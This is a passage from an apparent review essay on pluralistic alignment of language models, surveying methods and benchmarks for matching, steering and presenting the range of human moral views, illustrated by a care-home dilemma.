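3. Join the description and the examples into one long text. One time in five, leave the description out.
4. Have the model predict the text, but compute the cross-entropy loss only on the outputs. If the description is missing, skip the loss on the first output too, since nothing indicates what it should be.
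5. Adjust the model and move on, going through the data only once.

When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description and perhaps a question. Many answers are possible, so it keeps its loss low by spreading probability over them in the right proportions. For later outputs it can also use the earlier examples, and it learns to shift its probabilities toward this person or process. Shuffling the examples prevents it from relying on their order. The single pass matters because cross-entropy training matches frequencies well only until the model starts to memorise individual answers.

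The researchers tested three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B) on seven datasets not used in training. Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution significantly more closely than the base model in 10 of the 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in 1. The researchers believe it is the first method to beat base models on unseen datasets. The table gives Gemma's Jensen–Shannon divergences (lower is better) on five of the seven datasets.

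| Dataset | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers by country | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Opinions from a deliberation study | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.126 | 0.347 | 0.083 |
| Book preferences by group | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.051 |
| Balls drawn from an urn | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |

Averaged over all models and datasets, the divergence was 0.228 for instruction-tuned models, 0.083 for base models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Just over half of the improvement over base models comes from the urn task, where the description states how many balls of each colour there are. On the two datasets of people's opinions, the average fell only from 0.120 for base models to about 0.114. Spectrum Tuning therefore mostly restores the match with human views that instruction tuning loses, and improves little on the base model.

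Spectrum Tuning makes a model's spread of answers far easier to use. Without examples in the prompt, base models put only about half their probability on valid answers and the rest on other continuations of the text. After Spectrum Tuning, they put over 90% on valid answers. Another test drew 100 responses to each of 22 tasks with many correct answers. Given only a description of the task, Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 6.2 for the better of the base and instruction-tuned versions.

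The result depended on the choice of data. When Sorensen, Newman and colleagues applied the same procedure to tasks with a single right answer, the average divergence was 0.111, worse than that of the untouched base models. With an equally small set of varied tasks, it was 0.086. This supports the suspicion that instruction tuning narrows models because of what its examples contain, not because cross-entropy is the wrong loss.

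The paper also tested how well models adapt to examples in the prompt, for instance by predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Ordinary instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task close to what such models are trained to do.

A model trained this way does about as well as its base model on general tests, so it generally does worse than the instruction-tuned version. It also often fails to follow precise requests such as "in five words". The researchers suggest that developers may need separate models for giving the single best reply and for matching a spread of replies, because the two goals may conflict too much for one model.

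### What carries over to new questions

Surveys can't cover every dilemma that users bring, so a distributional method has to work on questions outside its training data. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, examined this kind of generalization in one small instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.2 1B, trained with cross-entropy loss on the recorded share of people who gave each answer.

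One dataset held 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans. Jo measured error by Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the options are, so confusing "a top priority" with "should not be done" counts as a larger error than confusing neighbouring options. Training reduced the average error on questions the model had not seen from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the randomness of the untrained model's answers with a single setting reduced it only to 0.17. Training on one topic improved the match on almost every other topic, most of all when the two were related, as with politics and trust in institutions.

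The other dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions like "Besides books, name something people read." Because the answers are open-ended, the task is closer to naming a moral concept than to choosing a survey option. The results were much weaker. Total variation fell from about 0.74 to 0.67 on unseen questions, and the share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched any human answer fell from about 30% to 20%. Results from a one-billion-parameter model are weak evidence of what larger models can do, but the contrast suggests that success on survey options may not carry over to free explanations.

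Training also changed unrelated abilities. After the survey training, the model did worse on most topics in a general knowledge test. After the *Family Feud* training, it did better on that test, but it cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without their punchlines. Jo suspects that practice on very short answers taught it to stop too soon. Developers who want varied moral explanations would therefore be wise to train on whole explanations rather than labels such as "promise" or "well-being".

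### Asking for the distribution

A cheaper approach leaves the model alone and changes the request. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, based theirs on an account of why raters narrow models. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. The researchers write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln b(y)

plus some noise, where r_true is the answer's real merit, b(y) is its probability under the base model, and α measures the raters' taste for typical text. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that human raters had marked as equally correct, and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

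Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model gives

p(y) ∝ b(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

If two answers have equal merit, the last factor is the same for both, and tuning raises the base odds to the power 1 + α/β. The care-home raters who chose the well-being answer in 90% of comparisons correspond to α = 1. At α = 0.57, raters would choose it in 78% of comparisons, and tuning at β = 1 would turn odds of 9 to 1 into about 31 to 1. The promise framing's share of answers would fall from 10% to 3.1%, although no rater thought it a worse reason. This is a rough illustration, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per word-piece and on general requests, and moral framings may behave differently.

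Their remedy is to ask for five responses, each with a probability, instead of one. This helps because the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list, rather than the one well-worn joke that "tell me a joke" tends to produce. In creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more. One version of the prompt asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, which seems well suited to finding rare moral concepts. The experiments covered stories, simulated dialogue, factual lists and synthetic data, but not moral explanations.

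When a model is asked for several answers with their probabilities, most of the benefit may come from asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers when asked plainly and 87.2% when asked to add probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities (93.8% against 92.4%).

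Language models estimate public opinion better by stating the probability of each answer than by answering repeatedly. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 survey questions and compared two ways of estimating how Americans had replied. The total variation distance from the real results was 0.46 when the model answered as 100 simulated respondents and 0.22 when it described the distribution. Description was more accurate even on the 25 questions where its error was largest (0.34 against 0.49). Part of the problem with simulated respondents is that they barely vary. In 57% of the cases tested, the same respondent gave the same answer to a question all 50 times.

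Accurately describing people's views would not by itself reverse flattening, since a model can report how often people cite the promise as a reason and still never use that reason itself.

### Sampling what the model states

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried to close this gap by training. In one test, Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small instruction-tuned model, had to simulate tossing a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. It could state such distributions correctly but gave heads a probability of 0.678.

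They used a form of reinforcement learning that draws a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. Whether a distribution is right depends on the whole group, but if every answer receives the group's score, every answer is exactly average and the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore reward each answer by

2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers in the group)

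Suppose 2 of 64 explanations of the care-home case cite the promise and the other 62 cite well-being, while the target shares are 10% and 90%. For each promise explanation, 1 of the other 63 also cites the promise, so the reward is 2 × (0.10 − 0.016), or about 0.17. For each well-being explanation, 61 of the other 63 also cite well-being, so the reward is 2 × (0.90 − 0.968), or about −0.14. Training then makes the promise framing more common until its share is about 10%.

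On kinds of distribution absent from the model's training, the new reward removed 36% of the error beyond what chance alone would produce. Direct cross-entropy training removed slightly less, and it lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58% to 48% and the instruction-following score from 51% to 28%. The new reward left both almost unchanged. In a separate run on survey answers and urn draws, it removed 80% to 92% of the excess error when the prompt stated the probabilities, and 56% to 69% when the model had to infer them from context, such as the respondent's country, as it would for a user's question about a care home.

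Rare outcomes remained difficult. Training lowered the coin's probability of heads to 0.041, a great improvement but still eight times too high. Outcomes that the model produces too rarely are hard to reinforce because the method can reward only answers that the model generates. If a framing has a probability of 0.5%, a group of 64 answers includes it only 27% of the time, and the other groups contain no example of it to reinforce.

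The method requires a finite list of outcomes, so applying it to moral explanations would also need a reliable way to sort them by framing. Arabi and colleagues suggest comparing free-form answers by similarity instead, but leave that to future work.

### Rare concepts in a well-matched model

Suppose a model matches the reference population perfectly, so that a moral concept found in 0.5% of human explanations of a case also appears in 0.5% of the model's. The chance that n independent answers all miss the concept is 0.995ⁿ. Most people ask only once, but a user would need 139 answers for an even chance of seeing the concept at least once and 598 for a 95% chance, and many of those answers would contradict each other.

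Across a million users the concept would appear about 5,000 times, so a perfect match would bring it back into use. Because the match holds for each question separately, the chance of seeing the concept depends on the facts of the case. But a person for whom it would be decisive is no more likely to see it than anyone else who asks the same question. Matching also keeps a rare concept as rare as it already is, whether or not that is fair.

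Real models match the spread of human views imperfectly, and the usual scores barely reflect the errors that matter most here. Wu and Bodhwani describe a group whose members choose three answers in the proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A model that predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0) has a total variation of only 0.1 but omits an answer that one person in ten gives. A model that predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has the same total variation and keeps all three answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence separates the two models, at 0.040 and 0.007, but it is also insensitive to the loss of very rare answers. Deleting a concept with a 0.5% share and giving that share to a common one raises the divergence from zero to about 0.002. The average error that remained after Spectrum Tuning was more than thirty times as large. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately for missing answers, which any test of rare moral concepts would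 have to do.

The human data can miss a rare concept entirely. If researchers ask 100 people to explain a case, there is a 61% chance that nobody mentions a concept with a 0.5% share. The target for that concept is then zero, and a model that fits the data perfectly learns to leave it out. With 1,000 people, the chance of missing it falls below 1%, but the expected number of mentions is only five, too few to estimate its share precisely.

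## Adopting a requested perspective

Under steerable pluralism, a concept's rarity doesn't matter once a user asks for it. If one person in 200 would bring up filial duty in the care-home case, a model that matches human frequencies will rarely mention it, but a steerable model should explain the case in terms of filial duty whenever a user requests that perspective.

### What the definition requires

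Sorensen and colleagues define steerability relative to a stated set of attributes, which can be values, schools of thought or groups of people. Given a question and one of these attributes, a steerable model produces an answer that "is consistent with, or follows from" the attribute. A model that can adopt the outlook of any political party on request might therefore still fail to adopt the outlook of a moral tradition.

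Being consistent with an attribute is a much weaker condition than following from it. The remark that the father will be lonely in the home is consistent with filial duty, but someone who had never heard of filial duty could make it. An answer brings a moral concept back into use only if it follows from the attribute, so that the attribute supplies the reason.

The number of faithful answers depends on the kind of attribute. Sorensen and colleagues point out that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, whereas members of a population may disagree.

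Adopting a requested perspective is easy to confuse with role-play, which succeeds when the character is convincing. A model can imitate a stern grandfather perfectly while reasoning only about comfort and safety, and it can argue from filial duty without playing a character. Wu and Bodhwani add that a plausible invented persona is not equivalent to a real survey respondent.

Personalisation aims to give an answer that suits a particular user, but steering does not have to, because people often want to understand views they reject. The daughter might request the filial-duty perspective just because she wants to understand why her aunt is so angry.

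Steering differs from flattery, which shifts the verdict toward what the user hopes to hear, because the user chooses only the moral perspective and the verdict follows from it, welcome or not. If a daughter asks for the filial-duty perspective hoping for reassurance, the faithful answer may be that she did wrong.

### Borrowing a comment from a smaller model

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for this purpose. It combines a large main model with a pool of small community models, each trained further on the writing of one community. The default pool has six, which the researchers made by training Mistral 7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media, mostly American. To answer from a requested perspective, the system takes three steps:

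1. Each community model writes a comment on the question.
2. The main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute.
3. The main model answers the question with that comment as a reference.

None of this requires access to the main model's internals, so it also works with commercial models.

Feng and colleagues tested steering on two datasets that later researchers have kept using. Value Kaleidoscope pairs a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, with a value, right or duty. The model must decide whether the value supports the act, opposes it or could go either way. OpinionQA contains survey questions with the answers of different groups of Americans, and the model must give a named group's most common answer.

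The system raised ChatGPT's accuracy on Value Kaleidoscope from 60.0% to 73.0% and Llama 2 13B's from 21.0% to 52.2%. The gains on OpinionQA were smaller, from 53.1% to 56.4% for ChatGPT and from 44.8% to 50.8% for Llama 2 13B. The OpinionQA gains were largest for political parties, as one would expect from a pool trained on partisan writing.

The system is also limited to the perspectives in its pool. If a user requests the filial-duty perspective and none of the six comments mentions what a child owes a parent, the main model can only pick the least unsuitable comment. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that no weighting of the components can recover a perspective that none of them contains.

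Developers can fill such a gap by adding a community model. Feng and colleagues trained additional models on descriptions of cultural norms, one for each continent, and ChatGPT's accuracy on Value Kaleidoscope rose from 73% to 78% when it used the old and new models together. To add such a model, developers need a body of text in which the community uses the missing concept, and someone must first notice that it is missing.

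### Activating values inside the network

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pool of models with a pool of 31 values. Ten come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values. The others come from cross-cultural research, moral theory and AI safety, and include Confucianism, honour, karma, face (a person's standing in the eyes of others) and ubuntu (an African ethic centred on community). As in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the system adds a value's direction to a model's internal numbers, but here it does so while the model writes a comment.

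To find the directions, the researchers generated pairs of texts for each value. Both texts in a pair describe the same scenario, but one expresses the value and the other opposes it, so the difference between them should reflect the value and not the topic. At each of the model's middle layers they then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that a text expresses the value:

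P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the layer's list of internal numbers, and w and b are the fitted parameters. The value's direction v is w scaled to length one.

The system handles a request as follows:

1. A separate classifier scores the relevance of all 31 values to the input and keeps the top six.
2. For each of the six, a Llama model with seven or eight billion parameters writes a comment while the system replaces h with h + εv.
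3. The main model answers with the help of the comment that best matches the requested value.

The number ε is the smallest step that brings the probe's estimate up to a threshold P₀. Adding εv to h raises w · h + b by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the step is

ε = (ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w · h − b) / ‖w‖

or zero if the estimate is already high enough. Suppose w · h + b is −1, which means the probe gives a 27% chance that the text expresses filial duty. With a threshold of 0.9 and a ‖w‖ of 2, the step is (2.2 + 1) / 2, or 1.6. Keeping the step small helps to keep the text readable. Only 0.7% of the comments came out as gibberish, compared with 11.9% for a simpler version with fixed steps. The system writes a separate comment for each value because combining several directions in one text made the output unstable and diluted every value.

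Zheng and colleagues tested the system mainly on health questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the Value Kaleidoscope part for five of the nine main models, with the better of two versions of VISPA.

| Main model | Plain prompt | Modular Pluralism | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.3 | 34.9 | 49.6 |
| ChatGPT | 65.6 | 47.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 41.8 | 52.6 |
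| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.1 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.5 | 46.2 | 63.1 |

VISPA did better than Modular Pluralism with all nine models, but a plain prompt did better than VISPA with four of them, and with five on the OpinionQA part. Modular Pluralism had helped ChatGPT in the original tests, but here it lowered ChatGPT's score by almost 19 percentage points, perhaps because models trained on political writing are little help with medical dilemmas.

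The way VISPA chooses which values to activate makes the plain prompt's success less surprising. It picks values from a fixed list by their relevance to the input, so the requested value may not be among the six. Many values in Value Kaleidoscope, such as property rights, aren't on the list. A capable main model that already understands the request may do worse when given a small model's comment about a related value. Zheng and colleagues observe that newer models are easier to steer without help.

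Activating values, as VISPA does, did not clearly work better than asking a model to take on roles. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents Ethos, a system that prompts one model to answer in several roles. On the general datasets from the Modular Pluralism study, with Llama 2 13B as the main model, Ethos scored 37.7% for steering and VISPA scored 37.3%.

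### Rewarding the right answer after reasoning

A developer with enough labelled examples can train the main model itself to follow requests. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, did this with reinforcement learning. The model receives a situation, a perspective and the possible answers, writes out its reasoning and chooses an answer. As in the training by Arabi and colleagues, it makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average. An attempt scores 1 if the final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. If two out of eight attempts are right, those two score 0.75 above the average and the others 0.25 below.

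The table shows the percentage of correct answers for this method and the alternatives tested. All rows except the last are for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no training | 62.4 | 53.5 |
| Training on answers alone | 77.1 | 67.7 |
| Training on human-written explanations | 78.7 | not tested |
| Training on explanations from GPT-4.1 Mini | 76.9 | 65.8 |
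| Rewarding right answers after reasoning | 81.1 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning, no training | 76.5 | 66.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from having labelled examples. On Value Kaleidoscope, training on answers alone added almost 15 points, and the reinforcement learning added another 4. Modular Pluralism, which needs no labelled examples, scored 63.3% with the same main model. The reinforcement learning matched the other training methods with only 10% to 20% of the data on Value Kaleidoscope and 25% to 30% on OpinionQA, but even that many labelled examples may be hard to collect for a rare moral concept.

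Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning led to the answer. They showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the situation and the reasoning, but not the requested perspective, and had it infer the answer. On OpinionQA, Claude's inference matched the model's answer 79.1% of the time before training and 70.3% after. On Value Kaleidoscope, the rate hardly changed. It was 77.3% after training, well below the 89.6% for the model trained on GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations.

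The researchers read 20 of the mismatched passages, and all of them contained phrases such as "on the other hand". They conclude that the training encourages the model to consider several perspectives. A less favourable explanation is that the reward never required the model to argue from the requested perspective, so the model could move between considerations as long as it finished on the right label. This matters for moral vocabulary because the framing is in the reasoning. Someone who asks for the filial-duty view wants to see how filial duty leads to the verdict, so an explanation is poor if an independent reader can't connect it to the verdict, even when the label is accurate.

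### Asking for more or less of a value

A request can also specify how strongly an answer should express a value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) define steerability with intensity. The request lists values, each with a target strength, and the measured strength of each value in the answer should be close to its target. This would let a user distinguish an answer that mentions the promise in passing from one that bases its conclusion on it. Their framework covers duties as well as values, including fidelity, W. D. Ross's name for the duty to keep promises.

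The difficulty is measuring how strongly a text supports or opposes a value. When Kim and colleagues had several models rate the same texts from −10 to 10, the ratings differed in sign 48% of the time. Having the models compare texts in pairs, and calculating scores from the comparisons, reduced the disagreement about sign to 29% and the average variance from 12.6 to 2.1. Using this measure, they found that models respond unevenly to requests for more or less of a value, and that a strong value tends to dominate when a request combines several.

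Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, use numerical scores to choose between existing answers. In their method, few-shot comparative regression, a model is given five similar scored examples and then scores every candidate answer on every value. A simple rule selects the candidate whose scores are closest to the user's value profile. Suppose the profile is 0.5 for care and 1 for loyalty. An answer that scores 0.9 for care and 0.4 for loyalty lies at a distance of √(0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.72. One that scores 0.4 for care and 0.9 for loyalty lies at √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, so the rule selects it.

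On moral questions from Reddit, labelled by moral foundation, the method picked the right answer 58.9% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 54.8% when the researchers put the profile in the prompt. Both figures are modest. Prompted models had particular trouble with profiles that were low on every value, because they kept preferring answers that scored high on those values. Using the distance rule to choose the answer instead of the model largely removed that bias. However, the method can't introduce a framing that none of the candidate answers contains.

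### Moving without getting closer

A model that changes its answer when a user names a group has responded to the request, but it may have responded wrongly. Wu and Bodhwani propose a diagnostic that separates the two:

Δ = D(default, human group) − D(steered, human group)

D is a measure of mismatch, such as total variation, and both terms compare the model with the same evidence about the group's views. A positive Δ means that steering brought the model closer to those views.

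In a hypothetical community, 40% of people would explain the care-home case by filial duty. A model does so 10% of the time by default, so its total variation distance from the community is 0.30. When asked to answer as a member of the community, it appeals to filial duty 70% of the time. It has moved 60 percentage points, but its distance is still 0.30, so Δ is zero. If it had moved to 90%, Δ would be 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, and the user would have had a more accurate picture of the community without steering. A move to 35% would be the smallest of the three but would bring the model closest to the community, with a Δ of 0.25.

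Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking that the improvement survives rewording of the request, that unrelated abilities do not suffer, and that answers barely change on questions where the group hardly differs from others. If the request names a value instead of a group, there may be no survey to compare the answers with. In such cases, Sorensen and colleagues suggest using human judges or reward models trained for that value.

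The accuracy scores for OpinionQA are a poor substitute for Δ because a model earns full marks whenever its most likely answer is the group's most common one. If 55% of a group favour a policy, a model that always favours it when answering as the group scores perfectly, although its total variation distance from the group is 0.45. Training for this score, as Zhang and colleagues did, could therefore teach a model to present the group as more uniform than it is.

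### Countries that differ too much or too little

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, tested whether simulated people from different countries differ from one another as much as real people do. For each survey question, they averaged the countries' answer distributions, giving every country equal weight, and measured each country's Jensen–Shannon divergence from that average. They then averaged over countries and questions. Dividing the result for simulated people by the result for real people gives the score, cultural divergence preservation. At 100% the differences are as large as in life, above 100% the model exaggerates them, and below 100% it understates them. (The researchers call understatement "flattening", which is a different thing from a narrowing of moral concepts.)

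The percentages make the underlying differences look larger than they are. When Chae and colleagues increased every country's deviation from the average in the human data by 50%, the score rose to between 231% and 254%.

The study simulated 300 people per country with each of four open models and each of three kinds of prompt. It used two surveys, one with six questions on social values in six countries and the other a personality test in three of those countries. The nine pairings of survey and country, each run with four models, give 36 cells for each kind of prompt.

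The simplest prompt told the model to answer as an average person born and living in a certain country. The country's divergence was more than one and a half times the human figure in 33 of the 36 cells. The most detailed prompt gave each simulated person an age, job, personality, religion, political leaning and other traits, and the divergence was less than half the human figure in 33 cells. A third prompt built a character from a one-line description, and the divergence was between half and one and a half times the human figure in 20 cells.

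Both failures probably came from the prompts. If 300 simulated people all answer as the average Kenyan, their answers cluster together and disagreement among Kenyans disappears. The detailed prompt, as the researchers acknowledge, drew traits from a fixed list without regard to the country, so the simulated populations of different countries were too alike to begin with.

Ordinary accuracy scores would have hidden the second failure. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, the detailed prompt came closest to the human answers in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, yet in all eight it understated the differences between countries more than the other two prompts did. Countries differ so little on these questions, compared with the models' errors, that erasing the differences barely affects accuracy. The new score measures only the size of the differences, so it could stay at 100% even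 if a model swapped two countries' answers. Catching that mistake would require a test like Δ for each country.

The models in this study chose numbers on a scale and gave no reasons. If the pattern holds for moral explanations, someone who asks how people in a certain country would see the care-home case might get the answer that filial duty settles it for everyone there. That answer would bring the concept back into use but misdescribe the people who hold it.

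### Having to ask

Steering helps only people who know what to request. A daughter who knows the concept of filial duty can ask how it applies to her case. If she doesn't know the concept, or doesn't think of it, she gets the default answer. The people who would learn most from an unfamiliar concept are therefore the least likely to ask for it.

A user can name a tradition or a community without knowing its concepts. Anyone who has heard of Confucianism can ask "How would a Confucian see this?", and a faithful answer would introduce the concept of filial duty. But broad requests like this carry the greatest risk of caricature. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can stereotype the people they are meant to represent.

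A system could also suggest perspectives itself. VISPA's first step does something similar, since it chooses six of 31 values for each case without being told which. Zheng and colleagues report how often it chose each one. If it chose evenly, it would pick each value in 19% of cases. In the steering tests, it picked harmfulness in 65% of cases and commonsense morality in 61%, but face in only 0.5% and ubuntu in 0.4%. It picked Confucianism, the value closest to filial duty, in 16%.

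Low figures may be correct, because face may have no bearing on most medical dilemmas. But nobody has shown that the classifier recognises the dilemmas where face matters. A suggestion system built this way could reproduce the narrowness it was meant to correct, at an earlier step that the user doesn't see. To test this, researchers would need cases where people from the relevant community say the rare concept applies, and would then count how often the system suggests it.

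Users' values can also be inferred from what they have written, so that they don't have to request a perspective. Kim and colleagues build value profiles this way. Such profiles can improve predictions of people's opinions. In one test, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 model for religious groups rose from 44.5% to 57.4%. But this approach does little about missing concepts, because a profile drawn from somebody's own writing mostly contains values they already express.

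### Values that resist weighing

Steering by weights faces a philosophical objection. Sorensen and colleagues describe tests in which a model must maximise a weighted sum of several objectives, for whatever weights the user sets. They concede that many value pluralists believe values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no scale on which one could be traded for another. They add that such tests, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with that view.

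In the care-home case, a weighted sum implies that enough extra comfort for the father always makes up for the broken promise, provided both weights are above zero. Someone who thinks comfort and promise-keeping are incommensurable denies that any amount of comfort can do this. On that view, good nursing might justify the move, but the daughter would still owe her father something for breaking the promise, however comfortable he was.

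A common argument for incommensurability is that two options can fail to be equal even when neither is better. Suppose the daughter can't say that keeping the promise is better or worse than a good care home. If both options had scores, the scores would have to be equal, and the slightest improvement to the home, such as a larger window, would make it the better choice. Most people in her position would find the window irrelevant. If they are right, the options were never equal, and no set of weights describes how they compare. One can answer that she is unsure of her weights, and that a larger window is too small an improvement to resolve her uncertainty. The argument then depends on whether she would still hesitate if she knew everything about her own values.

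Much of steerable pluralism survives even if the objection succeeds. A request for a single perspective does not require weighing one value against another. The model can explain the case by the promise alone, then by the father's well-being alone, and leave the daughter to decide between them. ValueFlow's intensities are also less vulnerable than they appear, because they can describe how much an answer dwells on each value without implying that one compensates for another. Comparative regression is more vulnerable because its distance rule adds up the mismatches on all the values and selects one answer as the best fit, so a close match on care can offset a poor match on loyalty. Anyone who thinks that care and loyalty have no common measure has reason to reject that choice, even when the model has scored every answer correctly.

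## Presenting the range of reasonable positions

A daughter who asks only whether she did wrong can't steer a model toward a concept she hasn't thought of. Under Overton pluralism, the model answers her question with every reasonable position, so it should raise both the broken promise and filial duty without being asked, provided positions based on them count as reasonable.

### What counts as reasonable

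Sorensen and colleagues define a correct answer as one that someone can conclusively verify or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. By this definition, there is a correct answer to when the father moved, but not to whether his daughter did wrong. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add further restrictions, for instance on safety grounds.

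The Overton window of a question x, written W(x), is the set of all reasonable answers to x. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output contains every answer in W(x) and no others. It can do this in a single response that combines the answers.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and polling people on which answers are reasonable, keeping those with a minimum level of support. They hope that seeing several conflicting judgments will make users deliberate, whereas a single confident judgment might simply sway them.

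### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani split success into two fractions. Let H be the reference set of positions that people support, and M the set of positions in the model's answer. M ∩ H is the set of positions in both, and vertical bars denote the number of positions in a set.

Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Suppose a survey about the care-home case produces a reference set of five positions:

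1. She did right, because her father is safer with nurses at hand.
2. She did wrong, because he will be lonely and decline faster.
3. She did wrong, because she overrode how he wanted to live.
4. She did wrong, because she broke her promise.
5. She did wrong, because a daughter owes her father her own care.

A model gives the first three positions and adds that she did wrong because only a doctor may make such a decision, a position nobody in the survey supported. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, and its validity is 3/4, or 0.75. A model that gives only the first position has perfect validity but a coverage of 0.2. One that lists twenty positions, including all five, has perfect coverage but a validity of 0.25. Developers also have to merge paraphrases before counting, or one position in several wordings could count as several.

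These scores depend on what counts as a position. If positions are verdicts, the reference set has only two, "she did right" and "she did wrong". The model that gave the first three positions then has a coverage of 1, although its answer includes neither the promise nor filial duty. A test for flattening therefore has to count framings, as with distributional pluralism.

### Variety inside one long answer

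Ordinary assistants may already be closer to Overton pluralism than their repetitive answers suggest. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, most of them requests for information or advice. They drew five answers to each question and measured how much the wording overlapped.

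| Questions | Word overlap, base | Word overlap, chat | Average length, base | Average length, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 0.17 | 0.36 | 37 words | 412 words |
| Open-ended | 0.11 | 0.34 | 149 words | 552 words |

The chat model's answers were much more alike than the base model's, but also much longer. To test whether a single chat answer contained the variety found across the base answers, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how fully it covered the content of each base answer, and how helpful that base answer was. On the open-ended questions, the base answers whose content the chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful. On the controversial questions, most base answers took one side, while chat answers shifted markedly toward presenting both. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment gathers into one answer the variety that was spread across many, and that little useful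 information is lost.

This is good evidence about information, at least for small models and questions in English, but much weaker evidence about moral framings. An answer that presents both sides gives two verdicts, possibly for the same kind of reason. Five samples are also too few to reveal the loss of a rare framing, because even one found in 10% of the base model's answers would be absent from all five more often than not. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of whole answers, so an unusual moral reason in a rambling answer would count as unhelpful along with the rest. A long answer can also contain many concepts that the model repeats in every other answer.

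Lake and colleagues also prompted the base model with examples and summaries of the chat model's answers. On the open-ended questions, the closest of the base model's five answers overlapped with a chat answer almost as much as chat answers overlapped with one another (0.33 versus 0.34). They take this to mean that alignment selects from what the base model can already produce and does not extend it. They did not examine what base models lack.

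### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking the people who hold each view. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, of which 15 are political and the others concern subjects such as work, religion and family. The 1,208 participants formed a politically and demographically representative sample of Americans. Each took three questions and did three things for each one:

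1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how far each represented their perspective.
3. They voted on whether they agreed with at least ten statements by other people.

The researchers then grouped participants who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if that group rates the model's answer at least 4 on average. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints the model covers, averaged over the questions.

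The eight models each scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight covers it raises the score to only 0.69, so the models left out many of the same viewpoints.

The basic score gives every viewpoint equal weight, which suits a search for rare concepts. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, where participants fell into six groups, an answer that represented only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a mixed group of about 5% would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. Seven of the eight models had lower weighted scores than a hypothetical model that covered only the largest viewpoint on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, which would make the threshold of 4 harder to reach.

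The OvertonScore measures how well an answer covers different perspectives, but not whether those perspectives are valid. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that the score always improves when an answer includes more perspectives, even though adding one group's view can lower another group's approval and longer answers are harder to read.

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions. They gave it each participant's written view and ratings of other models' answers. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the human scores and the automated scores.

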